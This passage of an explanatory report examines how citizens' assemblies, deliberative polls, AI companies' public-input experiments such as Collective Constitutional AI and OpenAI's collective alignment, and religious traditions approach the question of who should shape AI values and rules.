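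Facilitators can also shut down a subject. When a member in Belgium remarked that speakers on military AI kept mentioning Ukraine but never Israel's use of AI in Gaza, a moderator cut the member off and called on someone else. The expert briefly returned to the point later.

During drafting, members reduce many ideas to a few texts. The Swiss assembly sorted its concerns into eight clusters, narrowed them to five issues, set two objectives for each, and divided into five groups to write proposals. The whole assembly then edited the wording on a large screen. In Snohomish, members posted drafts on the walls and commented on sticky notes. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system whose error rate exceeds 15 percent, while others wanted a limit nearer 5 percent. Lay people can evidently debate a numerical limit on risk, at least when they can picture the errors.

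The Snohomish assembly required 80 percent support to pass a recommendation, and members voted anonymously by phone. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 35 of more than 50 proposals passed, and the final report listed those with between 50 and 80 percent as having "broad support". A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, received 79 percent. If all 29 members voted, that is 23 votes, and one more would have passed it.

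A high threshold stops a bare majority from speaking for everyone, but it favours statements too general for anyone to object to. The Belgian panel approved all nine of its messages almost unanimously. One member agreed with the content of the message about human oversight but abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate.

### The convener's reply

At the end, the convener should say which recommendations it accepts, which it rejects and why. Snohomish's council agreed to this before the assembly began, and HeraldNet expected the council's answer to follow public hearings. The members presented their report on July 8, 2026, and *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) covers how the council received it. Belgium held a ceremony in May 2024 where ministers, EU institutions, companies and civil society groups gave their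 reactions. In Switzerland, no public body had promised to answer, and the organisers describe the proposals as a basis for further discussion.

### The deliberative poll

The main alternative to an assembly is the deliberative poll, which Fishkin now runs from Stanford University. A random sample answers a survey, receives balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, puts questions to experts with opposing views, and then answers the same survey again. Participants don't write recommendations or need to agree. The result is the change in answers between the two surveys.

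A careful poll also surveys a control group of similar people who answer both times but never deliberate. Suppose that 300 people deliberate about licensing frontier models, and their support rises from 50 to 64 percent. Meanwhile, an AI accident makes the news, and support in the control group rises from 50 to 54 percent. The accident probably accounts for 4 of the 14 points and deliberation for the other 10. The organisers can also count how many people changed their minds. The net gain of 42 supporters could consist of 60 people who began to support licensing and 18 who turned against it.

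This design measures change much better than an assembly does, and it allows larger groups. Even a random sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 points, compared with 5 points for a sample of 450. But the organisers write every option in advance, so participants can't propose anything new, and the percentages don't show which argument persuaded them.

The Belgian panel borrowed the before-and-after survey but had no control group. On a scale of 1 to 5, average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and agreement that AI worried them fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers saw this as proof that panels transform their members. They may be right, but the departure of three members could also have shifted the averages, as could the speakers at the last weekend, who were there partly to counter criticism of AI. The survey is also hard to reconcile with what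 the panel wrote. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, yet in its first message the panel warned of lost pay and rising unemployment. Swiss members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, again without a control group.

Taiwan held a deliberative poll in March 2024. Its digital ministry, working with Stanford, texted 200,000 random phone numbers and brought about 450 people together online to discuss AI-made fakes and fraudulent advertisements. Participants strongly favoured making large platforms responsible for checking who advertises on them, and that July parliament passed an anti-fraud law that included such a duty. Scam advertisements were already a public grievance, so the law might have passed without the poll. Stanford has also run polls on AI with Meta and other companies.

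### Other processes

Earlier, in 2019, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and health researchers in Manchester convened two juries of 18 people for five days each. The jurors considered whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate.

The People's Panel on AI met during the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Connected by Data, a campaign group, recruited eleven people by lottery to follow the public events around the summit and write recommendations. The panel was too small to represent the country, but it gave ordinary citizens a presence in a week dominated by officials and executives.

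The Global Dialogues involve far more participants but much less discussion. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, has run them since 2024 with about 1,000 people from dozens of countries in each round. Participants come from an online survey panel. They answer open questions and vote on one another's answers but don't discuss them, so by Landemore's test this is consultation. The Dialogues do reach people in poorer countries, whom the lottery-based processes on AI have mostly missed. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in global AI governance, was designing a toolkit for community assemblies in September 2026.

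One European process covered AI among several topics. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

| Process and convener | Participants | Length | Question | Main conclusions | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juries on AI explanations, UK, 2019; data protection regulator and health researchers | Two juries of 18 | Five days each | Should AI explain its decisions at the cost of accuracy? | Accuracy first in health care; explanations matter at least as much in hiring and criminal justice | Regulator drew on the findings in its guidance |
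| People's Panel on AI, England, 2023; Connected by Data | 11, by lottery | Four days | What should happen next with AI? | A global AI body that includes citizens; help for workers; a continuing national conversation | No public body had promised one |
| Citizen panel, Belgium, 2024; foreign ministry | 60, by lottery | Three weekends | How should AI develop in Europe? | Nine messages, including human control, European investment and stricter rules on deepfakes | Reactions at a closing ceremony |
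| Deliberative poll, Taiwan, 2024; digital ministry | About 450, by random text message | One day, online | How should platforms deal with AI-made fakes? | Make platforms check their advertisers | Law passed four months later |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024; Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 a round, from an online panel | One online session | Varies by round | More trust in chatbots than in the companies that make them | No government had promised one |
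| Citizens' assembly, French-speaking Switzerland, 2025; EPFL AI Center | 40, by lottery | Four days | Which AI issues matter most, and what should be done? | 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a label for human work | No public body had promised one |
| Civic assembly, Snohomish County, US, 2026; county council | 29, by lottery | Three weekends | How should the county use AI? | 35 recommendations, including an oversight board and disclosure of AI use | Council promised a reply |
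| Panel on Democratic Resilience, EU; European Commission | About 150, by random selection | Three sessions | How can Europe strengthen democracy? | 23 recommendations, including safer online spaces | Commission says they will inform its work |

### Where the publics agree and where they part

The assemblies agree most clearly that people should keep control of important decisions. Snohomish's members wanted humans to make every final decision. The Belgian panel wanted a person involved throughout the process, especially in medicine and war. The Swiss members summed up their view as "good servant, bad master" and called for limits on how far AI systems can decide for themselves.

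All three also wanted to know when they were dealing with AI. Snohomish's members wanted county staff to disclose when AI had helped answer an email. The Belgians favoured labels on AI-generated images. The Swiss proposed a label certifying that a human had made something, an approach that assumes AI-made work will become the norm.

Each assembly also wanted AI to be checked by someone other than its developers or users. The Snohomish assembly proposed a board of technical experts, residents and county employees, and the Swiss assembly proposed an independent audit body. The Belgian assembly wanted the EU to be able to inspect training data and force companies to withdraw systems that break its rules.

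Some of this agreement comes from the method. Few people will vote against human control or transparency in general, and a high threshold or a search for consensus filters out proposals that divide members. Disagreement appears when applying a principle means giving something up. The Belgian panel declared almost unanimously that AI should help workers and not replace them, but it was making a recommendation for all of Europe and would not have to pay those workers itself. When Snohomish's members considered a similar rule for their own county, it failed. Rhodes, who is critical of AI, said that they couldn't justify making employers keep every worker while also paying for a system that did the work. The Swiss instead proposed taxing providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

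The British juries show that people also judge the same technology differently depending on its use. Jurors put accuracy ahead of explanation when a system was diagnosing strokes, but not when it was choosing whom to hire. A rule requiring explanations from every AI system would have gone against what they wanted for patients.

Other differences come more from the agenda than from the participants. The Belgian panel made AI's environmental footprint one of its nine messages, while Snohomish put it in an appendix because the county's question left it out. Belgian and Swiss participants called for public investment in AI research, which a county council would not have funded. The Belgian panel also wanted the EU to treat deepfakes as a high risk, but EU negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act two months before the panel first met.

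None of these governments invited citizens to decide whether a company should release a frontier model, how much risk it may impose or how fast it may proceed. In the Swiss survey, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the assembly's 20 proposals deals directly with that danger. The Belgian panel came closest to addressing who should make these decisions. It warned that a few mostly non-European companies, such as OpenAI, held the power to choose the direction of AI, and called such monopolies a possible danger to democracy. Its members felt they knew too little to go further, so they proposed a separate citizen panel on economic power and AI.

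## What happened when AI companies asked the public?

Between 2022 and 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta asked members of the public for their views through votes, surveys, interviews and moderated discussions, most of them about how chatbots should behave. In every case, the company chose the question and kept control of the final decision.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which also runs the Global Dialogues, to train a model on principles that ordinary people wrote. The experiment was called Collective Constitutional AI.

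The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles. A second model compares two answers to each prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training then rewards answers like the ones it picked. Because the principles are in plain English, people with no technical training can write them. Anthropic's staff had written the existing principles, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives that as the reason for the experiment, acknowledging "the outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values".

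*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because unscreened participants in the pilots had submitted off-topic statements. A Pew survey in March 2023 found that only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the screening excluded a large part of the affected public.

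Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements by itself, leaving only 275. Most of its criteria were uncontroversial, such as removing duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks. But it also removed statements that Anthropic could not turn into training principles, including a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. This left participants no way to raise the legitimate policy question of who may use AI.

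### How Polis measures agreement

The voting took place on Polis, an open-source platform that had earlier informed Taiwan's rules on ride-sharing. Polis looks for statements supported by people who otherwise have different opinions. As *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) explains, the software arranges the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and estimates the missing entries, since nobody votes on everything. It then places each person on a flat map using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most, and uses k-means clustering to group people who are close together on the map. Anthropic's participants fell into two groups, of 708 and 386 people before the organisers removed invalid entries.

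Polis then gives each statement a score called group-aware consensus. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the non-profit behind Polis, the software first estimates the chance that a random member of each group agrees:

(number who agree + 1) ÷ (number who voted + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and stop a few early votes from counting too much. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together. Suppose 98 people in a large group and 18 in a small one vote on two statements.

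| | Large group: agree | Small group: agree | Overall support | Estimates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 97 of 98 | 11 of 18 | 93% | 0.98 and 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Statement 2 | 87 of 98 | 16 of 18 | 89% | 0.88 and 0.85 | 0.75 |

A simple vote would favour Statement 1, but Polis favours Statement 2 because the small group is much less keen on Statement 1. In Anthropic's experiment, only Statement 2 would have met the 0.723 cut-off for entering the constitution. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent support in each to qualify.

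Huang and colleagues set the cut-off by matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, not by deciding how much agreement was enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it, then took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas. They feared that training might fail on a constitution of a very different length. This was sensible engineering, but it meant that the number of public ideas included depended on how many Anthropic's staff had written down.

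*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the method promising but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right. A minority that votes together can form its own group and block a statement, but a minority spread evenly across the groups can't. If one in ten people in each group objects to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores about 0.81 and passes, however strongly the objectors feel.

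Blair and colleagues found that the formula can give a higher score to a statement that most of the larger group does not support than to one that most of both groups support. If 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, a statement supported by 60 percent of each group scores 0.36. A statement supported by all 30 members of the smaller group but only 30 of the 70 in the larger group scores 0.43, although the total number of supporters is the same. They also criticise Polis for relying on a single division into groups, which can miss other important divides. They propose averaging over many divisions, each separating the supporters of one statement from its opponents, and found that this was much less sensitive to missing votes. That would have helped Anthropic, whose typical participant voted on only a few dozen statements.

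Scoring by consensus also discards the hardest questions. One proposed statement told the AI to put the common good above individual rights, and another told it to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither became a principle, because each appealed to one group more than the other. That conflict still arises when a user asks a chatbot whether vaccination should be compulsory. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

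### How the public's model compared

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Some proposals failed for lack of support, including "AI should be an ordained minister".

Anthropic trained two small models, Public and Standard, on the two constitutions, using the same data and settings for both. Human raters chatted with pairs of models and chose the answers they preferred, and the researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players.

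| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Stereotype bias (BBQ), nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The public's principles did not make the model less capable. The Standard model scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which means raters would prefer it about 53 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant, while Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference. The paper is inconsistent about what the score measures, since its results table labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse the finding.

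The clearest difference was in bias. The test asks questions that the given information doesn't answer and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. The Public model improved most on disability and physical appearance, which fits its constitution's emphasis on accessibility. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The evidence is weak because it comes from one benchmark and one pair of models, and Anthropic described the difference as small. Nobody directly tested whether either model followed its principles.

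When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why scientists accept that it happened, while the Standard model refused to answer. The Public model also declined more often to take a side on political issues. As a result, its answers to survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans' answers than the Standard model's were, across the political spectrum. Many people in the representative sample that wrote the Public model's rules seem to have wanted an impartial chatbot more than one that shared their views.

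In the Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, Anthropic reported that it had adopted a principle from the exercise, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. It did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole, which remained a research result.

### OpenAI's grants and rankings

OpenAI began in May 2023 with *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered ten $100,000 grants for outside teams to build and test democratic methods of deciding what rules AI should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and report within five months. The suggested questions included when a chatbot should give medical advice and whether it should offer emotional support. OpenAI argued that no single individual, company or country should dictate such decisions.

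OpenAI also said that the results would not be binding, at least for now, and that the teams' answers mattered less than their methods. Whether OpenAI later used those methods is therefore a fairer test of the ten projects than whether any of them changed ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported on the ten teams that a committee of staff and outside experts chose from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines on how a chatbot should handle subjects such as vaccines, and every guideline had more than 72 percent support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. But a few people in each session opposed any restriction on what the chatbot could answer, and a majority vote overruled them. Several teams found that opinions changed from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were more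 optimistic about AI than others. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, struggled because speech recognition software handled Tagalog and other local languages badly.

OpenAI then announced a "Collective Alignment" team, which would build a system for putting public input into its models and run pilots based on the grant projects. The team's main published result is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, looked at prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choice. They did not read the Model Spec or discuss the prompts with one another.

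To compare these rankings with its policy, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure makes the Spec look somewhat better than it should. OpenAI concedes that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the ranking model, so the model might have agreed with people even where the Spec was vague. And if OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, a model that ranked them at random would have agreed with people about half the time.

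Researchers and an AI system then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They were least likely to adopt changes to the most authoritative rules, which neither users nor developers can override.

OpenAI defended this filter by arguing that a person who ranks four answers to one prompt sees only that conversation. She might reasonably prefer a chatbot that writes a persuasive political message when asked, without considering what happens when millions of people ask for one. This is a good reason not to adopt the rankings automatically, but also to tell participants about the wider risk and ask them again. OpenAI accepted that people needed more context and more time to deliberate. It also admitted that it had not shown participants its final proposals, so they had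 no chance to say whether it had understood them.

### Meta's forums and Anthropic's interviews

Of the three companies, only Meta built its public input mainly around discussion between participants. Its Community Forums used the methods of the deliberative poll, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run them. According to Landemore, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in the first forum, held in 2022, on harassment in Meta's virtual reality products. Two more forums, on generative AI, followed in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people. Their topics included whether chatbots should tell users they are AI, how they should handle cultural differences, and how long companies should keep people's data.

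The 2023 forum involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Stanford's results show that most participants were willing to let a chatbot seem human or draw on past conversations if users knew about it, a kind of condition that polls often miss.

It is harder to tell what the forums changed at Meta, because neither Landemore nor Rose, who worked on the programme when he was at Meta, names a feature that the company changed as a result. Rose does say the programme grew into a consortium of several companies that consults people around the world about the design of AI, which suggests the companies find it useful.

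Anthropic consulted the public again in 2025, on a much larger scale. Landemore reports that the company used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages within one week. The interviewer asked how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

Interviews can reveal why people want what they say they want because they allow follow-up questions, which written surveys rarely do. But only Claude users took part, so the results don't represent the rest of the affected public. People's hopes for AI also reveal little about which decisions they would support. If a user says she wants help with her small business, Anthropic doesn't learn whether she thinks it should release a more dangerous model. The interviews were a form of consultation by Landemore's own definition.

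### Who wrote the 2026 documents?

The January 2026 constitution for Claude was the first complete rewrite in which Anthropic could use what it had learned. Accounts differ on how much outsiders contributed. Landemore mentions a handful of outside experts, while the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports more than a dozen external reviewers, including a California judge, a Vatican official and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain.

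In Anthropic's document, Askell and colleagues credit "many other contributors" besides the named authors, and thank external reviewers for "valuable contributions and feedback". The reviewers therefore did more than approve a finished text, and at fifteen they were more than a handful. But they were experts and clergy chosen by Anthropic, and the credits mention no survey, vote or assembly. Landemore is right that the general public was absent, which is the point that matters most to her.

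Zittrain noted that Anthropic has been open that its constitution for Claude is not one in the sense law students learn, "flowing from the governed". The company said it hoped an outside community would arise to critique documents like this one, though it remains free to ignore those critiques. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues responded on behalf of the Integrity Institute and urged Anthropic to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law.

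The form of the new document may also have made it harder to involve the public. The 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, and a participant could vote on each in a few seconds. Its successor is an 84-page explanation written mainly for Claude, with precision put ahead of accessibility, so a vote to agree or disagree with the whole document would not be meaningful. A citizens' assembly could still spend a weekend on a single conflict from the text, such as when Claude should put other people's interests above a user's request.

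OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec shows a similar shift. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is built around values because more capable models need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. This makes the public's role more important and more difficult. Almost everyone will approve of care and honesty, but people will disagree about how a model should apply them.

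The public had a somewhat larger role in OpenAI's document than in Anthropic's. Besides taking comments, OpenAI said its efforts to gather democratic input were one source of past changes to the document, and in March 2026 it said it was still investing in collective alignment.

### Were the pilots abandoned?

Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme, thinks the companies showed that the methods work and then failed to use them. She says OpenAI's grants never led to anything close to what its reach could support, and that Anthropic lacks only the will to use the methods. Rose, more mildly, says many early projects were "nice to have" and stayed separate from the companies' core decisions.

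Companies give several reasons for caution. Anthropic found the training much harder than it had expected. An early version of its experimental models answered the greeting "hey" by apologising for its harmful previous responses, and the team doubted it could have finished the work without the engineers who invented the method. Every stage, from moderating statements to rewording them as principles, required subjective judgements. Huang and colleagues also warn that public input into a model's values could distract from the company's other decisions, which their method did not address.

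OpenAI also relies on personalisation. It doubts that one set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, so it lets users adjust tone, style and, within limits, the point of view of an answer. This is a reasonable way to handle disagreements about how chatty a model should be, but it does not help with choices that affect other people, such as how much political persuasion the model should produce, because those people did not choose the settings.

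The charge that companies abandoned public input fits Anthropic best, because it had a working method in 2023 and did not use it for the 2026 constitution. The charge is less fair to OpenAI, whose grants led to a permanent team, a survey and changes to its Model Spec, though all of these were small for a company with a billion users. Meta repeated its forums, and other companies joined in.

A well-drawn sample of 1,000 people can estimate a country's opinion to within about three percentage points, while questioning millions of volunteers would still miss people who never volunteer. Rather than consult more people, the companies may achieve more by promising in advance to respond to participants' recommendations, as Snohomish's county council did for an assembly of 29. OpenAI came closest to this in 2025, when it published the changes it had adopted and some of those it had turned down, with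 reasons.

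## What do religious traditions say about who should shape AI, and how do they deliberate?

The companies that consulted the public kept control of the questions and the decisions. In his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV objects to such arrangements, arguing that communities must be able to shape the standards for AI before anyone sets them. Catholic teaching offers two methods for doing so, subsidiarity and discernment, and other religions have their own.

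### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo first describes a shift in power from governments, which used to direct most innovation, to private companies that operate across borders and now have more resources than many states. Some people, he writes, compete over the future of technology, others reflect on it, and most watch from afar and hope for the best.

Leo contrasts two biblical building projects. At Babel, people with a single language, technology and direction build a tower to make a name for themselves. In the Book of Nehemiah, Jerusalem's walls lie in ruins, and Nehemiah gives each family a section to rebuild, listens to their concerns and deals with opposition. Leo assigns sections of today's wall to researchers, entrepreneurs, workers, teachers, legislators and faith communities, among others. Nehemiah's example is less democratic than Leo suggests, since Nehemiah had already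 obtained a king's permission and decided what to build before he called the families together.

Leo makes his main argument in paragraphs 104 to 109. No AI system is morally neutral, because each one involves choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise. Alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values, doesn't make it neutral, because somebody still has to choose the values. If the people who control AI choose them alone, their moral vision becomes "the invisible infrastructure of these systems". Leo concludes that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". He wants developers to open their ethical frameworks to public discussion and submit them to shared standards of social justice.

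OpenAI defended public input by saying that many questions about model behaviour have no single correct answer. Leo can't use that defence, because the Church teaches that moral truth exists. He relies on human dignity instead. Every person is called to take charge of their own life and help form society, which implies that making a decision for people without consulting them wrongs them even if it turns out well.

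Leo's emphasis on correction partly explains why even people who care only about outcomes should care who chooses a model's values. Those who choose the values will sometimes choose badly, and the people who live with the results will often notice first. He therefore wants clear responsibility at every stage, so that someone must justify each decision and remedy any harm. Communities should be able "to make choices and corrections", because oversight that begins after others have set the standards comes too late. He accepts that this may mean adopting AI more slowly.

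It is less clear how much power Leo would give communities. In one paragraph they "contribute to discernment and oversight", which is an advisory role. In another they become "jointly responsible" for decisions about data and algorithms, which sounds like a share in the decision. He asks for independent checks, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and routes of appeal, but doesn't propose a body with a vote or a veto. He is specific about what has gone wrong and much less so about who would decide instead, so the constitutional lawyer Longo is generous to praise the encyclical's "institutional specificity" in *Building Babel or Rebuilding Jerusalem*. Leo does say, though, that the Church's social teaching supplies principles and leaves technical solutions to others.

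### Subsidiarity

Pope Pius XI gave subsidiarity its systematic form in 1931. Under this principle, higher authorities should not take over what individuals, families, associations and local communities can do for themselves, but they must support these smaller bodies and coordinate their work.

People often invoke subsidiarity to argue for limits on state power. Leo argues that in digital matters large technology companies have replaced the state as the highest level, and that they set the conditions under which everyone else works. In his view, governments must then make sure that schools, universities, religious institutions and local groups have a voice in decisions the companies would otherwise make alone.

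In practice, subsidiarity means assigning each decision to the most local body able to make it. A school can decide whether its pupils may use a chatbot in class, and Snohomish County can decide how its own staff use AI. But no parish or county can contain the consequences of releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon, so that decision goes to national governments or international bodies. Communities therefore get considerable power over how people use AI locally but much less over release, acceptable risk and the pace of development, where the public already has the least influence. Leo's demand that local bodies contribute to higher-level decisions is meant to close this gap, but it needs a procedure that subsidiarity alone doesn't provide.

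The Martens Centre's *Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a think tank linked to Europe's Christian democratic parties, adds that AI could weaken the bodies that subsidiarity depends on. Platforms deal directly with individuals and bypass the families, churches, associations and local newspapers in which people learn to form judgements together.

### Discernment

Leo describes the Church's social teaching as "a process of shared discernment". In shared discernment, a community uses prayer, listening and reasoning to work out what God wants it to do. The Synod of Bishops, which advises the pope, described the procedure in the Final Document of its 2024 assembly. The assembly followed several years of listening sessions in parishes, dioceses, countries and continents, according to America magazine (2024). National Catholic Register reported that 355 members were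 present for the vote on the document, which Pope Francis then adopted directly.

The leaders of a discernment process first define the question and give participants the information they need. Participants have time for prayer, scripture and reflection, and try to set aside their own interests. They then listen to each person and look for the widest possible consensus, "without hiding conflicts or searching for the lowest common denominator". The leaders state the consensus, and the participants say whether it represents them.

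The competent authority, often a bishop, then decides. If the consultation has produced an agreement, he may not depart from it without a compelling reason, which he must explain. Members who disagree should still respect and carry out the decision, but they may help evaluate it later and can appeal to a higher authority.

| | Lottery-chosen assembly | Catholic discernment |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Residents picked at random, with quotas to resemble the population | Church members who hold a role, win election or receive an appointment, often after wide consultation |
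| On what authority | Their resemblance to the public and the convener's mandate | Their baptism and, for clergy, their office |
| What counts as a reason | Evidence, argument and experience | All of these, plus scripture, church tradition and prayer |
| How disagreement ends | A vote, often with a high threshold, and then the convener's choice | The bishop or pope decides, and members should accept the decision |
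| Duty to reply | Only if the convener has promised | A standing duty to explain any departure from agreed advice |

The Catholic procedure improves on some of the AI exercises in two ways. Discernment requires leaders to check their summary with the participants, whereas OpenAI's participants in 2025 never saw the proposals that staff drew from their rankings. The Church also has a general duty to explain, whereas Snohomish's organisers had to obtain a promise of a reply for one assembly.

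But the bishop judges whether his own reason is compelling, and the Synod calls his authority to decide "inviolable". Lafont objected to asking the public to defer to a few hundred strangers, and a Catholic who loses the argument must defer to one man, though she belongs to the same church and accepts his office. The Synod also admitted that the Church doesn't always practise what it recommends. It asked that pastoral councils, through which lay people advise priests and bishops, be mandatory and function in practice, and warned that its vision would not be credible without concrete changes soon. Leo makes the same demand of the Church in his encyclical.

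An AI company or a legislature could copy the steps up to the check on the summary without sharing any Catholic belief, but not the ending, because citizens owe a company no obedience.

### Other traditions

No other large tradition has an office like the pope's, so "the Hindu view" or "the Protestant view" of AI is harder to state than the Catholic one. The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral* (2026) cites the religious studies scholar Tomoko Masuzawa for the point that Buddhists and Hindus did not see their traditions as clearly bounded religions until European scholars described them that way.

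Several religious bodies and leaders had already reached conclusions close to Leo's. *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, in The Indian Express, reports that the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, resolved in 2023 that Christians must help shape emerging technologies, not merely respond after their communities are affected. In 2025 Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, said that AI's moral compass must not depend solely on "the small group developing the technology". *God, Humanity and AI* (Jones, 2025) quotes Gong and describes a Nigerian coalition of Muslim and Christian leaders with similar aims.

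Jones also gives an example of religious groups influencing a decision. In 2025 a bill backed by President Trump included a ten-year ban on state laws about AI. The National Association of Evangelicals, the National Latino Evangelical Coalition and Mormon Women for Ethical Government opposed the ban in an open letter, and the Senate removed it from the bill. Many others also opposed the ban, so the letter may not have been decisive. The groups were defending the right of states, a lower level of government, to act, as subsidiarity would recommend. A separate letter from evangelical leaders asked Trump for AI tools that cure diseases but "not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

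Religious traditions also differ in how they settle disagreements. The Quran praises believers who conduct their affairs by mutual consultation, or *shura*, and instructs Muhammad to consult his companions before deciding. Muslim jurists have long disagreed about whether a ruler who has consulted must follow the advice. AI companies face the same question when they consult the public, and they have mostly decided that the advice does not bind them. Islam has no single global authority, though two multinational Islamic bodies have issued formal positions on AI, according to Calm Faith's *Faith & Technology*.

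Rabbinic Judaism relies on argument and majority rule. In a famous story in the Talmud, a heavenly voice supports Rabbi Eliezer in a legal dispute, and his colleagues overrule it, saying that the law is "not in heaven". The Mishnah, the earliest rabbinic law code, explains that it records minority opinions so that a later court can rely on them. Snohomish similarly printed proposals that had majority support but fell short of 80 percent. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism applied the rabbinic method to AI, approving a ruling on who is responsible when an autonomous machine breaks Jewish law.

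Orthodox Christians make major decisions through councils of bishops, but a council gains full authority only when the wider Church accepts it. This gives ordinary believers a kind of veto, and acceptance can take generations. When the Orthodox churches held a council in Crete in 2016, four of the fourteen stayed away, and the council's authority is still disputed. Frontier developers may release several models in a year and would not wait for such a process.

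Buddhist monastic rules require a monk to put a motion to the whole community, whose silence counts as consent. If a dispute persists, the rules allow a majority vote with tally sticks. Eighteenth-century Sikhs met in the *Sarbat Khalsa*, an assembly of the whole community that passed resolutions in the presence of their scripture. Classical Hindu law referred doubtful questions to a council of learned Brahmins, a body that resembled an expert panel more than a citizens' assembly.

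All these procedures settle matters within a community, or among its monks or scholars, and none was designed to represent outsiders. Across traditions, religious groups have responded to AI mainly with statements and meetings. Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i and Greek Orthodox organisations sent representatives to a New York roundtable with AI companies in 2026. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who also took part, told reporters that "religious communities see priorities differently".

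### What believers think

The statements above come from leaders, but surveys suggest that practising Christians in the US use AI more often than pastors do. Barna, a research company that studies American Christianity, surveyed 1,514 US adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors the following month. Among practising Christians, 44 percent used AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31 percent of all adults. Among pastors, 16 percent said they used it often, and hardly any said very often. One in three practising Christians wanted their pastor's guidance on AI, but 12 percent of pastors felt ready to give it. Barna ran the research with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and has an interest in how they adopt AI.

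If these figures are roughly right, many lay people have more experience of AI than the clergy who speak for them. A company or government that consults only clergy would miss that experience.

Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,200 Americans who attend Protestant services at least monthly. According to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*, 61 percent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. The share was 67 percent among those with evangelical beliefs and 55 percent among the others. Respondents split almost evenly on whether a pastor should use AI to help prepare a sermon.

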